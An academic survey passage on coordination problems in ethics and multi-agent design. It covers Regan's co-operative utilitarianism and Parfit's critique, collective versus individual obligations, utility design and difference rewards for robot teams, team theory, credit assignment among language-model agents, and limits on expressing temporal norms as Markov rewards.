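Another reply appeals to symmetry. The two agents are in the same position, so the theory must require the same act of both, and it is better for both to push than for neither to. Regan answers with a second case, in which the outcome is worth 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one pushes and 0 if neither does. The symmetry argument again implies that both should push, but the result is then worse than if only one had pushed, and each agent acts wrongly by the theory's standard, because not pushing would have raised the value from 3 to 4.

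A third proposal, which Regan attributes to Peter Singer and others, is to divide the credit for what a group achieves among its participants. Suppose a benefit worth 50 units requires 60 participants, 59 people are already taking part, and Jones could produce 1 unit of good elsewhere. His share of the credit for joining would be 50/60, or about 0.83, so under this proposal he should go elsewhere, and the group loses 50 units to gain 1. Dividing the credit can also lead people to join an effort that already has more than enough participants.

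### What a moral theory might guarantee

Regan evaluated theories by what happens when people *satisfy* them, meaning that they actually do what the theory requires and do not merely try to. He defined three properties:

- A theory has *PropAU* if any agent who satisfies it produces the best consequences that agent can produce in the circumstances. This can be called individual success.
- A theory has *PropCOP* if, when all agents satisfy it, they produce the best consequences they can produce together. This can be called universal success.
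- A theory is *adaptable* if, in any situation, the agents who satisfy it produce the best consequences they can produce together, given the behaviour of the agents who do not satisfy it.

An agent who follows act-utilitarianism produces the best outcome it can given what the others do, but a group whose members all follow it may not produce the best outcome they could together. The reverse is true of a theory that tells each agent to do its part in the pattern of actions that would be best for everyone. If Whiff and Poof both follow that theory, they both push and produce 10. But if Poof doesn't push, the theory still requires Whiff to push, which produces 0, whereas not pushing would produce 6.

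Adaptability covers every case in between. It requires the joint action of S, the set of agents who satisfy the theory, to maximise W given everyone else's actions. It therefore implies universal success, the case where S contains everyone. It also implies individual success, because if one member of S could have improved the result alone, S as a whole could have improved it too.

### Why acts alone are not enough

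Regan calls a theory *exclusively act-oriented* if whether an agent satisfies it depends only on which act the agent does, and not on how the agent decides or what it is trying to do. Such a theory gives Whiff a conditional target. For each thing Poof might do, it picks out "push", "do not push", or both, and Whiff satisfies the theory if and only if he does an act it picks out.

Regan proved that no such theory can be adaptable:

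1. Suppose an exclusively act-oriented theory is adaptable. It then guarantees both individual and universal success.
2. Suppose Poof does not push. The theory must allow Whiff at least one act.
3. By individual success, any act it allows must be the best one given that Poof does not push. Not pushing yields 6 and pushing yields 0, so the theory allows only not pushing.
4. By the same reasoning, if Whiff does not push, the theory allows Poof only not to push.
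5. If neither pushes, both therefore satisfy the theory. But they produce 6 when they could have produced 10, so universal success fails, which contradicts the first step.

The argument applies whenever a joint action is not the best available, but each agent's part in it is the only best choice given what the others do. Regan expected many familiar cases to have this structure, including voting, paying taxes and saving resources during a shortage. The original corridor lacks this structure because both ways of matching are equally good, so "match the other robot" is adaptable there. If one side becomes slower than the other, no pair of conditional targets is adaptable.

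The proof assumes that the theory requires nothing beyond the act. Regan illustrates this with a trick theory under which an agent must, if its partner does not push, hold its finger farther from its button than the partner does. Two agents who do not push can't both do that, so they can't both satisfy the theory, which makes it adaptable in this case. The theory is absurd, but it shows how an extra requirement can exclude the inferior outcome.

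A perfect method for identifying the right act would not help. Suppose Whiff and Poof each have an infallible procedure for finding what act-utilitarianism requires. If neither pushes, both may have followed the procedure correctly, because its answer for each of them was not to push.

### Co-operating with whoever else is co-operating

Regan's own theory, *co-operative utilitarianism*, requires each agent to co-operate with whoever else is co-operating, so as to produce the best consequences possible given what everyone else does. In outline, an agent should:

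1. be ready to do its part in a joint effort
2. identify the others who are willing and able to do theirs
3. establish how everyone else will behave
4. find the best plan for the co-operators, given that behaviour
5. do its part in the plan.

If Poof refuses to co-operate and does not push, Whiff should not push either, since that produces the best result open to him. If both are co-operating, each recognises that the other is co-operating, and both push.

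The proof's third step does not hold for this theory. When Poof does not push, Whiff must still not push, but not pushing is no longer enough to satisfy the theory, because Whiff must also have correctly judged whether Poof was available to co-operate. Attitudes and beliefs count as well as acts, so if both agents are selfish and push only because each wrongly thinks pushing will serve its own interests, they produce 10 without having co-operated.

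Identifying the co-operators is harder than the outline suggests. Suppose Poof is willing to co-operate but miscalculates and thinks the best plan is for Whiff alone to push. If Whiff checks only that Poof is willing, Whiff pushes, Poof does not, and the result is 0. Whiff could also check Poof's calculations, but Poof might then make his first mistake while checking Whiff's calculations. Any further check could also contain a mistake, and a check that had to detect its own mistakes would be circular.

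In Regan's solution, an agent starts by treating everyone else as a possible co-operator and removes those who will not act on their own conclusions. It then finds the best plan for those who remain, removes anyone who has made a mistake, and repeats the process with the smaller group. It stops only when all the remaining agents are stopping too, because an agent that continued could still make a mistake. Agents who follow the procedure correctly never remove one another, so they end up acting on the same plan.

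Oddly, as Regan acknowledges, the procedure does not determine whether agents who have made no mistakes all stop or all go round again when they reach the point where they could stop. As in the original problem, there is more than one way for everyone to comply. But here both ways lead to the best plan, whereas with the buttons one way leads to 6.

Co-operative utilitarianism doesn't explain how agents should form the beliefs it requires. To "identify the co-operators" is just to have correct beliefs about who they are, whether from evidence or a lucky guess. Programs that read each other's code have one possible source of evidence. The theory can therefore guarantee a good result for those who satisfy it and still fail the guidance test. As a practical shortcut, Regan recommends estimating who is willing to help, and how many, then doing one's part in a sensible plan for that group.

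Regan also admits a case his theory cannot handle. Suppose Poof would be unwilling if Whiff believed him willing, and willing if Whiff believed him unwilling. Any belief Whiff formed about Poof's willingness would then be false, so Whiff could not satisfy the theory. Regan considers such cases rare and expects any plausible adaptable theory to face them.

As he points out, his definitions also favour his theory by counting the consequences of the acts that agents choose but not the consequences of deciding. If Whiff and Poof took so long to identify each other that the opportunity passed, the loss would not count against the theory's adaptability.

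### Parfit's simpler remedy

The philosopher Derek Parfit had commented on Regan's manuscript but came to think the project was misguided. In *What We Together Do*, an unpublished draft, Parfit (1988) distinguishes an *objectively right* act, which is what one ought to do if one knew all the relevant facts, from a *subjectively right* act, which is what one ought to do given what one has reason to believe.

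He illustrates the difference with ten miners trapped by rising water. They are either all in shaft A or all in shaft B, with equal probability. Closing one floodgate saves all ten if they are in A and none if they are in B, and closing another does the reverse. Closing a third saves nine wherever they are. One should close the third gate, even though it is certainly not the objectively right act.

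Parfit argues that people deciding what to do should aim at subjective rightness, and that Regan's criticism concerns only objective rightness. In Regan's case, Whiff should predict what Poof will do and maximise the expected good. If each knows that the other is a sensible act-utilitarian, each should expect the other to aim for the best outcome. If Whiff instead thinks Poof is equally likely to push or not push, pushing still has the higher expected value, at 5 compared with 3 for not pushing.

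Parfit also offers a fix for the theory of objective rightness. Act-utilitarians can keep their claim about individuals and add that several people together act rightly only if they produce the best outcome they could produce together. He says this one added sentence can replace the second half of Regan's book. On this view, if neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, each has acted rightly but together they have acted wrongly. Parfit sees no contradiction in this, because several people who are each weak may be strong together.

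One of his own examples gives another reason to separate the two kinds of rightness. Two rescuers who cannot communicate each choose A, B or C. If both choose A, they save nine lives. If both choose B or both choose C, they save ten. Otherwise they save nobody. The sensible choice is A, which stands out like the tenth lever in the *Other-Play* game. But two agents who satisfied co-operative utilitarianism would have to save ten, so the theory's standard of success is a poor guide to action in this case.

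In Regan's defence, he wrote that his main concern was theory, and he never claimed to be solving a practical problem. He wanted to know whether instructions to individuals could guarantee the best result for any group that followed them. Parfit's extra sentence doesn't answer that question, because it is a claim about what "we" should do, not an instruction to any individual. Parfit accepts this and replies that a claim about objective rightness doesn't need to be applied.

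Parfit's practical advice can also fail. If a credible joker tells each agent that the other will not push, each should believe the joker, so neither pushes and they produce only 6. Parfit blames the joker, not the theory, and argues that no other policy would do better overall in such problems.

Parfit's remedy allows "we acted wrongly" to be true even when "each of us acted rightly" is also true. If that is possible, the claim about the group doesn't follow from the claims about its members. But Parfit was not committed to treating groups as moral agents. He adds in a footnote that if treating them as agents makes no sense, act-utilitarians can't extend their theory in this way, but then they don't need to, because there is nothing the group ought to have done.

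### When is another agent a partner?

Parfit and Regan disagree partly about how Whiff should regard Poof. Parfit's advice has Whiff predict what Poof will do, whereas Regan's theory has Whiff first check whether Poof is available to cooperate. Portmore (2013), in *Consequentialism and Coordination Problems*, examines the same choice using a case in which the two "agents" are one driver's foot and hands.

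You are driving behind a slow lorry and will lose your job if you arrive late. You can keep both your job and your licence only by accelerating and changing lanes together:

| | Hands change lanes | Hands steer straight |
|---|---|---|
| Foot accelerates | 0 | −10 |
| Foot does not accelerate | −10 | −5 |

This has the same structure as Regan's case. Suppose you are so angry that you intend to ram the lorry. On the view that Portmore calls *actualist*, you should take what your hands will do as given, like the path of a hurricane. They will steer straight, so your foot should not accelerate. But this ignores that your hands will do whatever you decide. The view also, strangely, requires you to accelerate while changing lanes, because that combined act has the best prospect, yet forbids you to accelerate.

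On the *possibilist* view, you should do your part in the best pattern of action that is possible if everyone involved forms the right intentions. This gives the right answer for the driver. But the best pattern still counts as possible when another person will certainly refuse to take part. If Poof is determined not to push, Whiff would still have to push, and the result would be 0.

Portmore defends a position between the two. He thinks you should treat someone as a partner if you can ensure that they do their part, for example by having the right attitudes yourself, and as a force of nature if you can't. You can ensure that your own hands do their part, but not that a stubborn stranger does. He concludes that our most basic duty is to have the attitudes we have most reason to have, and that we ought to perform an act only if fulfilling this duty ensures that we perform it.

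Like Regan, Portmore therefore gives up the idea that duties concern only acts. But they differ on who counts as a partner. If Poof is willing to cooperate but Whiff has no influence over him, Regan would count Poof as a partner. Under Portmore's test, as he first states it, Poof seems to be a fixed part of Whiff's circumstances instead.

### Collective duties without individual ones

In a second line of argument, Tamminga and Hindriks (2019) use logic to examine whether a group can have a duty that none of its members has. In *The irreducibility of collective obligations*, they assume for the sake of argument that a group is only a set of individuals and its action only a combination of theirs, then ask whether statements about a group's obligations are equivalent to statements about its members' obligations.

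In this model, a moral code gives each joint action the value 1 if it is ideal and 0 if it is not. One of an agent's actions *dominates* another if it does at least as well whatever the other agents do, and better in at least one case. An agent's *optimal* actions are those that none of its other actions dominates. An agent ought to bring something about if every one of its optimal actions ensures it. The same definitions apply to groups, whose actions are combinations of their members' actions.

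Suppose Angela and Bob can save a drowning man if they both swim to him or if they both use a motorboat, but not if they do different things:

| | Bob swims | Bob uses the boat |
|---|---|---|
| Angela swims | 1 | 0 |
| Angela uses the boat | 0 | 1 |

As a pair, Angela and Bob have two optimal actions, "both swim" and "both use the boat". Each saves the man, so the pair ought to save him. But for Angela alone, neither swimming nor using the boat dominates the other. Both are optimal, and neither ensures a rescue, so she has no individual obligation to save him. The same is true of Bob. If she swims and he takes the boat, the man drowns even though each has met every individual obligation.

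Individual obligations do not imply group obligations either. Suppose Angela could save the man by swimming and Bob could save him by using the boat, each without help. Swimming is then Angela's only optimal action, so she ought to swim. But the pair has no obligation to make sure she does, because it would be just as good if Bob went alone.

Either a group or its members can thus have an obligation that the other lacks, but group and individual obligations never contradict each other. If a group ought to bring something about, no member or subgroup ought to prevent it. Two overlapping groups can have conflicting obligations, however. In another version of the example, Angela and Bob can save the man by swimming, while Bob and Charlotte can save him by using a boat that only Charlotte can operate. The first pair ought to swim and the second pair ought not to, so Bob can't help both pairs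 meet their obligations. The three together have neither obligation.

The model cannot represent Regan's case properly because it scores outcomes only as 1 or 0, which removes the difference between 6 and 0 that made not pushing attractive. If only "both push" counts as ideal, Whiff's only optimal action is to push, because not pushing never leads to the ideal. Tamminga and Hindriks instead rely on cases with several ideal joint actions, such as the corridor.

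### Group plans and member obligations

Angela and Bob can coordinate by adopting a plan. Tamminga and Hindriks, drawing on earlier work by Tamminga and Hein Duijf, treat a group plan as a list of one or more of the group's optimal actions. Every member adopts the plan, knows that all the members have adopted it, knows that the others know this, and so on. Each member then has a *member obligation* to do its part in one of the listed actions.

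Under some plans, every member can meet their obligations while the group fails in its duty. Suppose Angela and Bob adopt the plan "either we both swim or we both use the boat". Angela swims, which is her part in the first option, and Bob takes the boat, which is his part in the second. Both have met their member obligations, but the man drowns.

A plan, which is a list of group actions, coordinates the group if it is *closed*. This means that replacing one member's part in any listed action with their part in another always gives an action that is also on the list. "Both swim" is closed because it lists only one action. When Angela and Bob could each save the man alone, "at least one of us goes" isn't closed, because each could stay, relying on the other to go, and "both stay" isn't on the list. "Angela goes, and Bob may go or stay" is closed.

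A closed plan can be split into a separate list of permitted acts for each member, because swapping in the members' parts one at a time never leads outside the plan. Members can therefore act at the same time without seeing one another, so a closed plan passes the guidance test. If all of them meet their member obligations, the group meets its own obligation.

As in the corridor, W does not determine which of the two equally good plans to adopt. A closed plan can also fail if someone departs from it. If Bob takes the boat after they both agreed to swim, Angela's member obligation is still to swim, whereas Regan's theory would require her to take account of what Bob is doing.

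Member obligations also differ from individual obligations. Once the pair has agreed to swim, Angela would break her member obligation by taking the boat, but she would not break any individual obligation. If either could save the man alone and they have agreed that Bob will go, Angela meets her member obligation by staying on the shore, even though her individual obligation is to swim.

Tamminga and Hindriks therefore deny that the plan reduces the group's obligation to its members' obligations. The group can even fulfil its obligation when no member does, for example if both agreed to swim and both take the boat instead. They also argue that the group's obligation comes first, because the members work out their own parts from what the group ought to do.

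### Which premise should go?

An individualist can object that Tamminga and Hindriks compare the group's duty with the wrong individual duties. In their model, an individual obligation is one that Angela can meet whatever Bob does. One could say instead that each should do what the other does. Angela and Bob meet these conditional duties exactly when they save the man, so in this case the group's duty seems to reduce to theirs. The model can't express conditional duties, so it doesn't rule out this objection.

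Regan's proof rules it out as a general solution. In his case, if each agent must do what is best given the other's act, both can meet their duties while the group does worse than it could. An individualist who wants a reduction that covers this case must therefore reject another premise.

One option is to reject individual success and hold that Whiff should push regardless of what Poof does. Both then do their duty exactly when the pair does its best, but if Poof doesn't push, Whiff's duty requires reducing the value from 6 to 0. Another option is to follow Regan and make duties about how people decide. His instructions apply to each person separately, which individualists may welcome. But following them requires each person to find the best plan for a group, and Tamminga and Hindriks would regard that reference to the group as essential.

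Individualists can also deny that the group had a duty. Parfit holds that only individuals make decisions and deserve blame, and that a "group decision" describes what the group's members decided. On this view, the outcome in which both push is better, but that alone doesn't make it anyone's duty to bring it about.

Collectivists reject the premise that a group can fail in its duty only if some member fails in theirs. Their view is most plausible when the members could have organised themselves. If Angela could have shouted "Swim!" to Bob, it seems natural to say that the pair should have saved the man. But an individualist can explain this too, by saying that Angela should have shouted. The model would then have to include shouting among her available acts.

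The disagreement is clearest if Angela and Bob had no way to communicate. Tamminga and Hindriks accept that "ought" implies "can", but in their model a group can do something if some combination of its members' acts would ensure it, even if the members have no way to settle on that combination. Angela and Bob could have saved the man in this sense, so they ought to have done so. An individualist can reply that two strangers who couldn't coordinate could not have saved him in the sense that matters for duty, and that if they made different choices, it was bad luck.

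## Can a designer split a global objective into local ones?

Angela and Bob had to find a shared plan themselves, but an engineer who builds the agents can choose what each agent pursues. The engineer starts with W, the total the group should maximise, and looks for individual payoffs that lead to a high W when each agent pursues its own. Each agent must also be able to work out its payoff from what it can observe.

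### Paying each agent for the difference it makes

The simplest choice is to give every agent W itself, but an agent in a large group can hardly detect its own effect on W. Suppose 100 robots make deliveries and W is the total number delivered each day. When one robot tries a new route, its effect on W is mixed with random variation in the other 99 robots' counts. If all the robots' daily counts vary independently and by the same amount, that robot needs about 100 times as many days to detect an improvement in W as in its own count.

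Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, studied payoffs that reduce this problem. The best known of this kind, the *difference reward* or *marginal contribution*, is

Dᵢ(a) = W(a) − W(∅, a₋ᵢ),

where ∅ means that agent i is absent. Agent i can't affect the subtracted term, so when it switches actions, Dᵢ changes by exactly as much as W. W is therefore an exact potential for these payoffs.

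Difference rewards also correct the mismatch in the lift example between each robot's own wait and the hospital's total. Suppose two robots are at lift A, where each waits 1 minute for every robot there, and none are at lift B, where each would wait 2 minutes for every robot there. A robot waits 2 minutes whether it stays or moves to B, so it has no reason to move, although moving would cut the total from 4 minutes to 3. A difference reward instead penalises the robot for the minutes it adds to the total. It adds 3 minutes at A (the total of 4, minus the 1 minute the other robot would wait alone) and 2 at B, so it moves.

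According to *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, a designer can subtract from W any quantity that the agent cannot affect, and the resulting payoff will stay aligned with W. For example, the payoff could compare the agent's action with a default action, or with the average over all its actions. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* adds that agents usually find such payoffs much easier to learn from than W. But it warns that payoffs that depend only on each agent's own action generally can't be aligned with W. In the corridor, a robot could never learn to match from a payoff that depended only on its own side.

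### A stable but poor result

Because W is their potential, difference rewards produce exactly the same equilibria as giving everyone W, including the bad ones. Suppose site A is worth 1.00, B is worth 0.99 and C is worth 0.005, and W is the total value of the sites that the robots cover. Robot 1 can reach A or B, and robot 2 can reach A or C:

| | Robot 2 at A | Robot 2 at C |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 at A | 1.00 | 1.005 |
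| Robot 1 at B | 1.99 | 0.995 |

If robot 1 is at A and robot 2 is at C, neither will move. Robot 1 contributes 1.00 and would contribute only 0.99 at B. Robot 2 contributes 0.005 and would contribute nothing at A, which robot 1 already covers. Their total stays at 1.005, although it would be 1.99 if robot 1 moved to B and robot 2 moved to A.

Some randomness can free the robots. Li, He and colleagues (2018), in *Potential Games Design Using Local Information*, suggest *logit learning*, in which agents usually choose the action with the higher payoff but sometimes choose a worse one. If the robots take turns, the long-run share of time they spend at each joint action a is proportional to e^(W(a)/T), where T sets the amount of randomness. With T = 0.1, they spend over 99.9% of their time at the best joint action. Escape is easy here because robot 1 loses only 0.01 by moving to B. If every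 way out involves a large loss, the agents may take a very long time to reach the best joint action.

### How much can a payoff rule guarantee?

The *price of anarchy* measures the worst case. It is the lowest ratio, over a whole class of games, between W at an equilibrium and the highest W possible. Marginal contributions guarantee at least one half if W is zero when nobody acts, extra activity never lowers W, and returns diminish, so that an agent adds less when others are already doing more. Let a be an equilibrium and a* the best joint action:

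1. Imagine that the agents could carry out a and a* at the same time. W would then be at least W(a*), because extra activity never lowers it.
2. Because returns diminish, adding a* to a raises W by no more than the sum of what each agent would contribute if it alone switched to its part in a*.
3. At equilibrium, none of these contributions is larger than what the agent contributes now.
4. Because returns diminish, the agents' present contributions add up to no more than W(a). So W(a*) is at most 2W(a).

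In the three-site example, the ratio is 1.005/1.99, or about 0.505. It approaches one half as B's value approaches 1 and C's approaches 0, so marginal contributions cannot guarantee a ratio above one half across the class.

Other payoff rules can. Paccagnan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, studied problems in which W adds up over sites and each site's contribution depends on how many agents choose it. If one robot covers a site as well as several do, a rule only has to fix what fraction of the site's value each robot there receives. For large groups, the rules compare as follows:

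| Rule | One robot at the site | Two | Three | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Equal share | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 50% |
| Optimal rule | 1 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 63% |

Equal shares solve the three-site example. Robot 2 would receive 0.50 at A but only 0.005 at C, so it joins robot 1 at A. This cuts robot 1's share to 0.50, so robot 1 moves to B for 0.99. Robot 2's move to A lowers W from 1.005 to 1.00, so no payoff with W as its potential could reward that move. Equal shares have a different potential, which lets the robots reach the highest W.

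In other cases, equal shares can keep robots together when the group would gain more if they spread out. Suppose two robots are at a site worth 1, and one of them could cover another site worth 0.49. It stays because its share is 0.50, so the group misses out on the other 0.49. Under the optimal rule it would receive only 0.42 for staying, so it would leave. The optimal rule guarantees at least 1 − 1/e of the maximum total value, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee more across a wider class of problems with diminishing returns.

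Typical results are better than these worst cases. Paccagnan and Marden simulated 100,000 random problems in which ten vehicles each chose between two targets and succeeded with probability 0.8. The worst equilibrium reached 72% of the highest W with marginal contributions (the guarantee was 56%), 74% with equal shares (57%) and 80% with the optimal rule (69%).

A rule with a good guarantee at equilibrium may be a poor choice if the agents have to stop before reaching equilibrium. *Best Response Sequences and Tradeoffs in Submodular Resource Allocation Games* (2024) describes a trade-off between the guarantee at equilibrium and the guarantee after one round of best responses.

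The guarantees are much weaker if returns increase. Suppose ten robots can each do a private job worth 1 or join a shared job that is worth k² when k robots do it. If they all do their private jobs, W is 10, and under equal shares no robot gains by switching to the shared job alone. If they all joined the shared job, W would be 100. Paccagnan and Marden prove that equal shares still give the best possible guarantee when returns increase, but here that guarantee is only 10% of the maximum W.

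### When agents see only their neighbours

A robot that shares a site can work out its payoff by counting the robots there, but some global objectives depend on the joint choices of agents that can't observe each other. Suppose three robots stand in a line and each sees only the robots next to it. The global objective W is 1 if the robots at the two ends use different radio channels and 0 otherwise. Whether an end robot should switch channels depends on the channel of the robot at the other end, which it can't see, so no payoff based only on what it sees can track W.

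Li, He and colleagues show that when each agent has finitely many actions, local payoffs with the global objective W as their exact potential exist only if a set of linear equations has a solution. In effect, the change in W when an agent switches actions must not depend on agents outside its neighbourhood.

*Designing Games for Distributed Optimization* (Li and Marden, 2013) avoids this limit for continuous actions, such as how much traffic to send along each route. Li and Marden assume that the designer wants to minimise a smooth, convex cost, so every local minimum is also a global one. Each agent keeps extra *state variables*, its estimates of every agent's current action, and passes amounts of these estimates to its neighbours.

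The rules for passing estimates between robots keep the average estimate correct. Suppose robot 1's action in the line of three is 2. Robot 1 can start with an estimate of 6 for that action, while the others start with 0. It passes 4 to robot 2, which passes 2 on to robot 3, so all three hold the correct value of 2. If robot 1 raises its action to 3, its estimate rises by 3, and the robots can spread the increase in the same way.

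Each agent's cost combines the global cost, calculated from the estimates in its neighbourhood, with a penalty for disagreement between neighbours' estimates. Li and Marden prove that this is a potential game and that at every equilibrium all estimates are correct and the agents minimise the true global cost. The communication network must be connected and meet one further condition from a short list, such as having an odd number of agents.

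In one simulation, ten agents divided traffic among five routes, and each agent could see the traffic of at most two others. Costs fell more slowly at first than under a centralised method, but the agents took about as long to settle.

Li and Marden also prove that the extra variables are necessary in general if all agents in the same kind of neighbourhood must use the same payoff formula. They construct two problems, A and B, with six agents in a line. Every agent in B has the same surroundings as some agent in A. If each agent in B copies its counterpart's best action in A, the result is an equilibrium for B but not the optimum.

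### Limits that agents must meet together

Some constraints apply to agents jointly, such as a cap on the total power they draw. In *Decoupling Coupled Constraints Through Utility Design*, Li and Marden (2014) extend their method to linear constraints of this kind. Each agent keeps an estimate of part of the excess over the limit, and the estimates always add up to the true excess. The method adds a penalty to each agent's own cost function, equal to μ times the sum of the squares of the positive estimates in its neighbourhood.

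At equilibrium, the agents minimise the sum of their own costs plus μ/n times the square of any excess, where n is the number of agents. Suppose two robots each want 3 kW, each bears a cost equal to the square of its shortfall, and their total is capped at 4 kW. They should draw 2 kW each, but they draw 2.5 kW each if μ is 1, 2.1 kW if μ is 9, and 2.01 kW if μ is 99. The excess therefore approaches zero only as μ grows without limit.

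If even a brief overload would blow a fuse, the designer can replace the penalty with a *barrier*, a cost that rises without limit as the agents approach the cap. Agents that start below the cap stay below it at every step. A barrier can't enforce an exact total, because it needs some room below the cap.

### Must the payoffs form a potential game?

All of these designs produce potential games. In *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria*, Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014) studied problems in which agents choose resources, each resource produces welfare that depends on who uses it, and a rule fixes each user's share. Total welfare is the sum over resources, and the shares need not add up to it. They proved that, for these problems, any rule that guarantees an equilibrium without randomisation must produce potential games.

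Sharing welfare equally can fail to produce an equilibrium, even though it seems fair. Suppose an expert robot and a trainee each choose between two identical sites, and robots at the same site split its welfare equally. The expert produces 2 wherever it works, and the trainee adds nothing. When they are together, each receives 1, so the expert leaves to receive 2 alone. The trainee now receives nothing, so it follows, and they keep moving forever. If each robot instead receives its marginal contribution, the welfare it adds to the site, the expert always receives 2 and the trainee always receives 0, so neither has a reason to move.

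Gopalakrishnan and colleagues show that a rule guarantees an equilibrium in every game of this class if and only if it is a generalised weighted *Shapley value* of some welfare function, which may differ from the real one. The ordinary Shapley value assigns each agent its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the agents could arrive. The generalised version can give agents different weights and give some priority over others. These rules always produce potential games, in a slightly broader sense that allows for the weights and priorities.

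The theorem applies to rules that must work for every set of resources and every set of available actions. It doesn't imply that every game with an equilibrium has a potential, and the escort and the explorer are a counterexample to that claim. Other rules may also work if the designer knows more about the available actions. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues cite such a rule for coverage problems in which each agent can choose only one resource.

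The game's potential function need not be the global objective W. If separate firms are dividing real revenue, their shares must add up to the total, and marginal contributions may not. For at least one welfare function with diminishing returns, every weighted Shapley rule that divides the true total has a game in which even the best equilibrium reaches only half the highest possible W. With marginal contributions, the best joint action is always an equilibrium.

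### Agents with different information

*Team theory*, which the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed, studies agents that share the objective W but observe different things. Each agent needs a decision rule that gives an action for everything it might observe. A set of rules is *person-by-person optimal* if no agent can raise the expected value of W by changing only its own rule. It is *team-optimal* if no joint change to the rules can raise that value.

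Radner showed in 1962 that person-by-person optimality implies team optimality under certain conditions. The main ones are that W is smooth and concave (shaped like a dome) in the agents' actions, and that no agent's action affects what another observes. If no agent can raise such a W by changing its own action, no combination of changes can raise it either.

Smoothness matters as well as concavity. Suppose two robots lift opposite ends of a bed, and W is the height of the lower end. This W is concave, but it has a crease where the two ends are level. When both ends are on the floor, neither robot can raise W alone, but they can raise it together.

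When Radner's conditions hold, agents can sometimes coordinate without seeing each other at all. Suppose two power stations each observe only the shortfall in their own district, x₁ or x₂. The shortfalls vary independently around zero, with a negative value meaning a surplus. Station i adjusts its output by aᵢ, and

W = −(a₁ + a₂ − x₁ − x₂)² − a₁² − a₂²,

so both imbalances and adjustments are costly. Station 1 does best by setting a₁ to half of x₁ minus the average value of a₂, and station 2 does best by following the corresponding rule. The only pair of rules that satisfies both conditions is a₁ = x₁/2 and a₂ = x₂/2, so it is also team-optimal. Each station can work this out from W and the probabilities, without a convention.

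In 1968, the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen showed what can go wrong when one agent's action affects what another observes. In a version of his example, robot 1 sees exactly where a cart is in a corridor and can move it. Robot 2 then gets a noisy reading of the cart's new position and has to meet it. The cart's starting position is normally distributed around the corridor's midpoint with a standard deviation of 5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The penalty is 0.04 times the square of the distance robot 1 moves the cart, plus the square of the distance by which robot 2 misses it.

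Suppose each robot multiplies its observation by a constant to choose a position. Under the best pair of such rules, robot 1 moves the cart about 96% of the way to the midpoint, and robot 2 waits near the midpoint. The expected cost is about 0.96, and neither robot can lower it by changing only its own rule, even to a more complicated one.

Now suppose the robots agree on two marks, 5 units either side of the midpoint, and robot 1 moves the cart to the mark on the side where it started. Robot 2 can then nearly always tell from its reading which mark the cart is on, and the expected cost falls to about 0.40. The marks work as a code, which helps only if both robots change their rules, so a designer who improves one rule at a time may never find such a code.

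### Credit among language-model agents

Teams of language models resemble Witsenhausen's robots because each message changes what later agents read. Researchers often train such teams using a single score for the final answer, so they must solve the problem of *credit assignment*, which is working out how much each message contributed to that score.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies difference rewards to a pair of models that answer maths questions. A Thinker writes out reasoning and a Solver gives the answer. The Thinker's reward is based on the pair's score minus the Solver's score when working alone. The same formula can't be applied to the Solver, because without it there would be no answer. The Solver's reward instead combines the pair's score with its solo score.

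In the main comparison, accuracy on 500 questions was 1 to 2.2 percentage points higher with the method than when both agents received the team's score, for all four models tested. Results on other tests were mixed, and one model's accuracy on a smaller test fell from 57.5% to 45%. The method also used more computation, so the comparison does not show that it would do better given the same amount of computation.

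Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, point out that removing an agent measures the value of its presence, not of the particular message it sent. The resulting error is the same for every message the agent might have sent at that point, so it doesn't affect how those messages rank, but it can distort comparisons between agents.

The method replaces one message with an alternative and reruns everything that follows. With four reruns per alternative, its rankings correlated at 0.69 with reference rankings based on 16 reruns. A model trained to predict each message's value reached only 0.29. The method is unbiased if the record includes everything that affects later steps, or if the rerun can redraw any random part correctly. This isn't guaranteed if a message changes something outside the system that the researchers can't restore.

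Reruns also take a lot of compute. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that the amount grows with the length of the record and the number of messages. If only eight reruns are available for five messages, each message gets fewer than two on average, which is too few to compare alternatives.

Even exact credit depends on how the other agents currently behave, because the reruns hold their behaviour fixed. An agent may therefore earn no credit for a message in a new code if the reader hasn't learned the code. Similarly, robot 1 gains nothing by moving the cart to a mark while robot 2 still waits near the midpoint.

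## Can norms that apply over time be written as rewards?

Agents usually act many times, and some norms, such as "take turns giving way", concern the whole series of actions. Machine-learning researchers describe such situations as a sequence of *states*. At each step the agents act, each receives a number called a *reward*, and their actions help determine the next state. Each agent tries to choose a policy that maximizes its expected total reward.

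A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the current state and what the agents do in it, not on how they got there. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10 if γ is 0.9.

This total can serve as the global objective W, and it works well for norms that judge each step separately. If the corridor robots meet every day, a reward of 1 for each safe pass and 0 for each collision makes W highest exactly when they always pass safely. The same 1-or-0 reward works for any norm that lists the permitted joint actions in each state, as long as every state has at least one. Norms that connect one step to another are harder to express.

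### Keeping to the same side in two wards

Suppose a cleaning robot goes back and forth between two wards. It may keep left or right, but it must keep to the same side in both wards so that the staff know where to expect it. The state is the ward the robot is in.

Let A(left) and A(right) be the discounted total rewards the agent can earn in the first ward, and B(left) and B(right) those it can earn in the second. The norm requires A(left) + B(left) and A(right) + B(right) each to be greater than both A(left) + B(right) and A(right) + B(left). But the first two sums add up to the same amount as the last two, so they can't both be greater, and no Markov reward can express this norm.

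*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves this for the mirror-image case, in which an agent must choose a different action in each of two states. Swapping the labels "left" and "right" in one ward turns one case into the other. Changing the discount factor or how actions lead from state to state doesn't help. In another of the paper's examples, a robot on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one.

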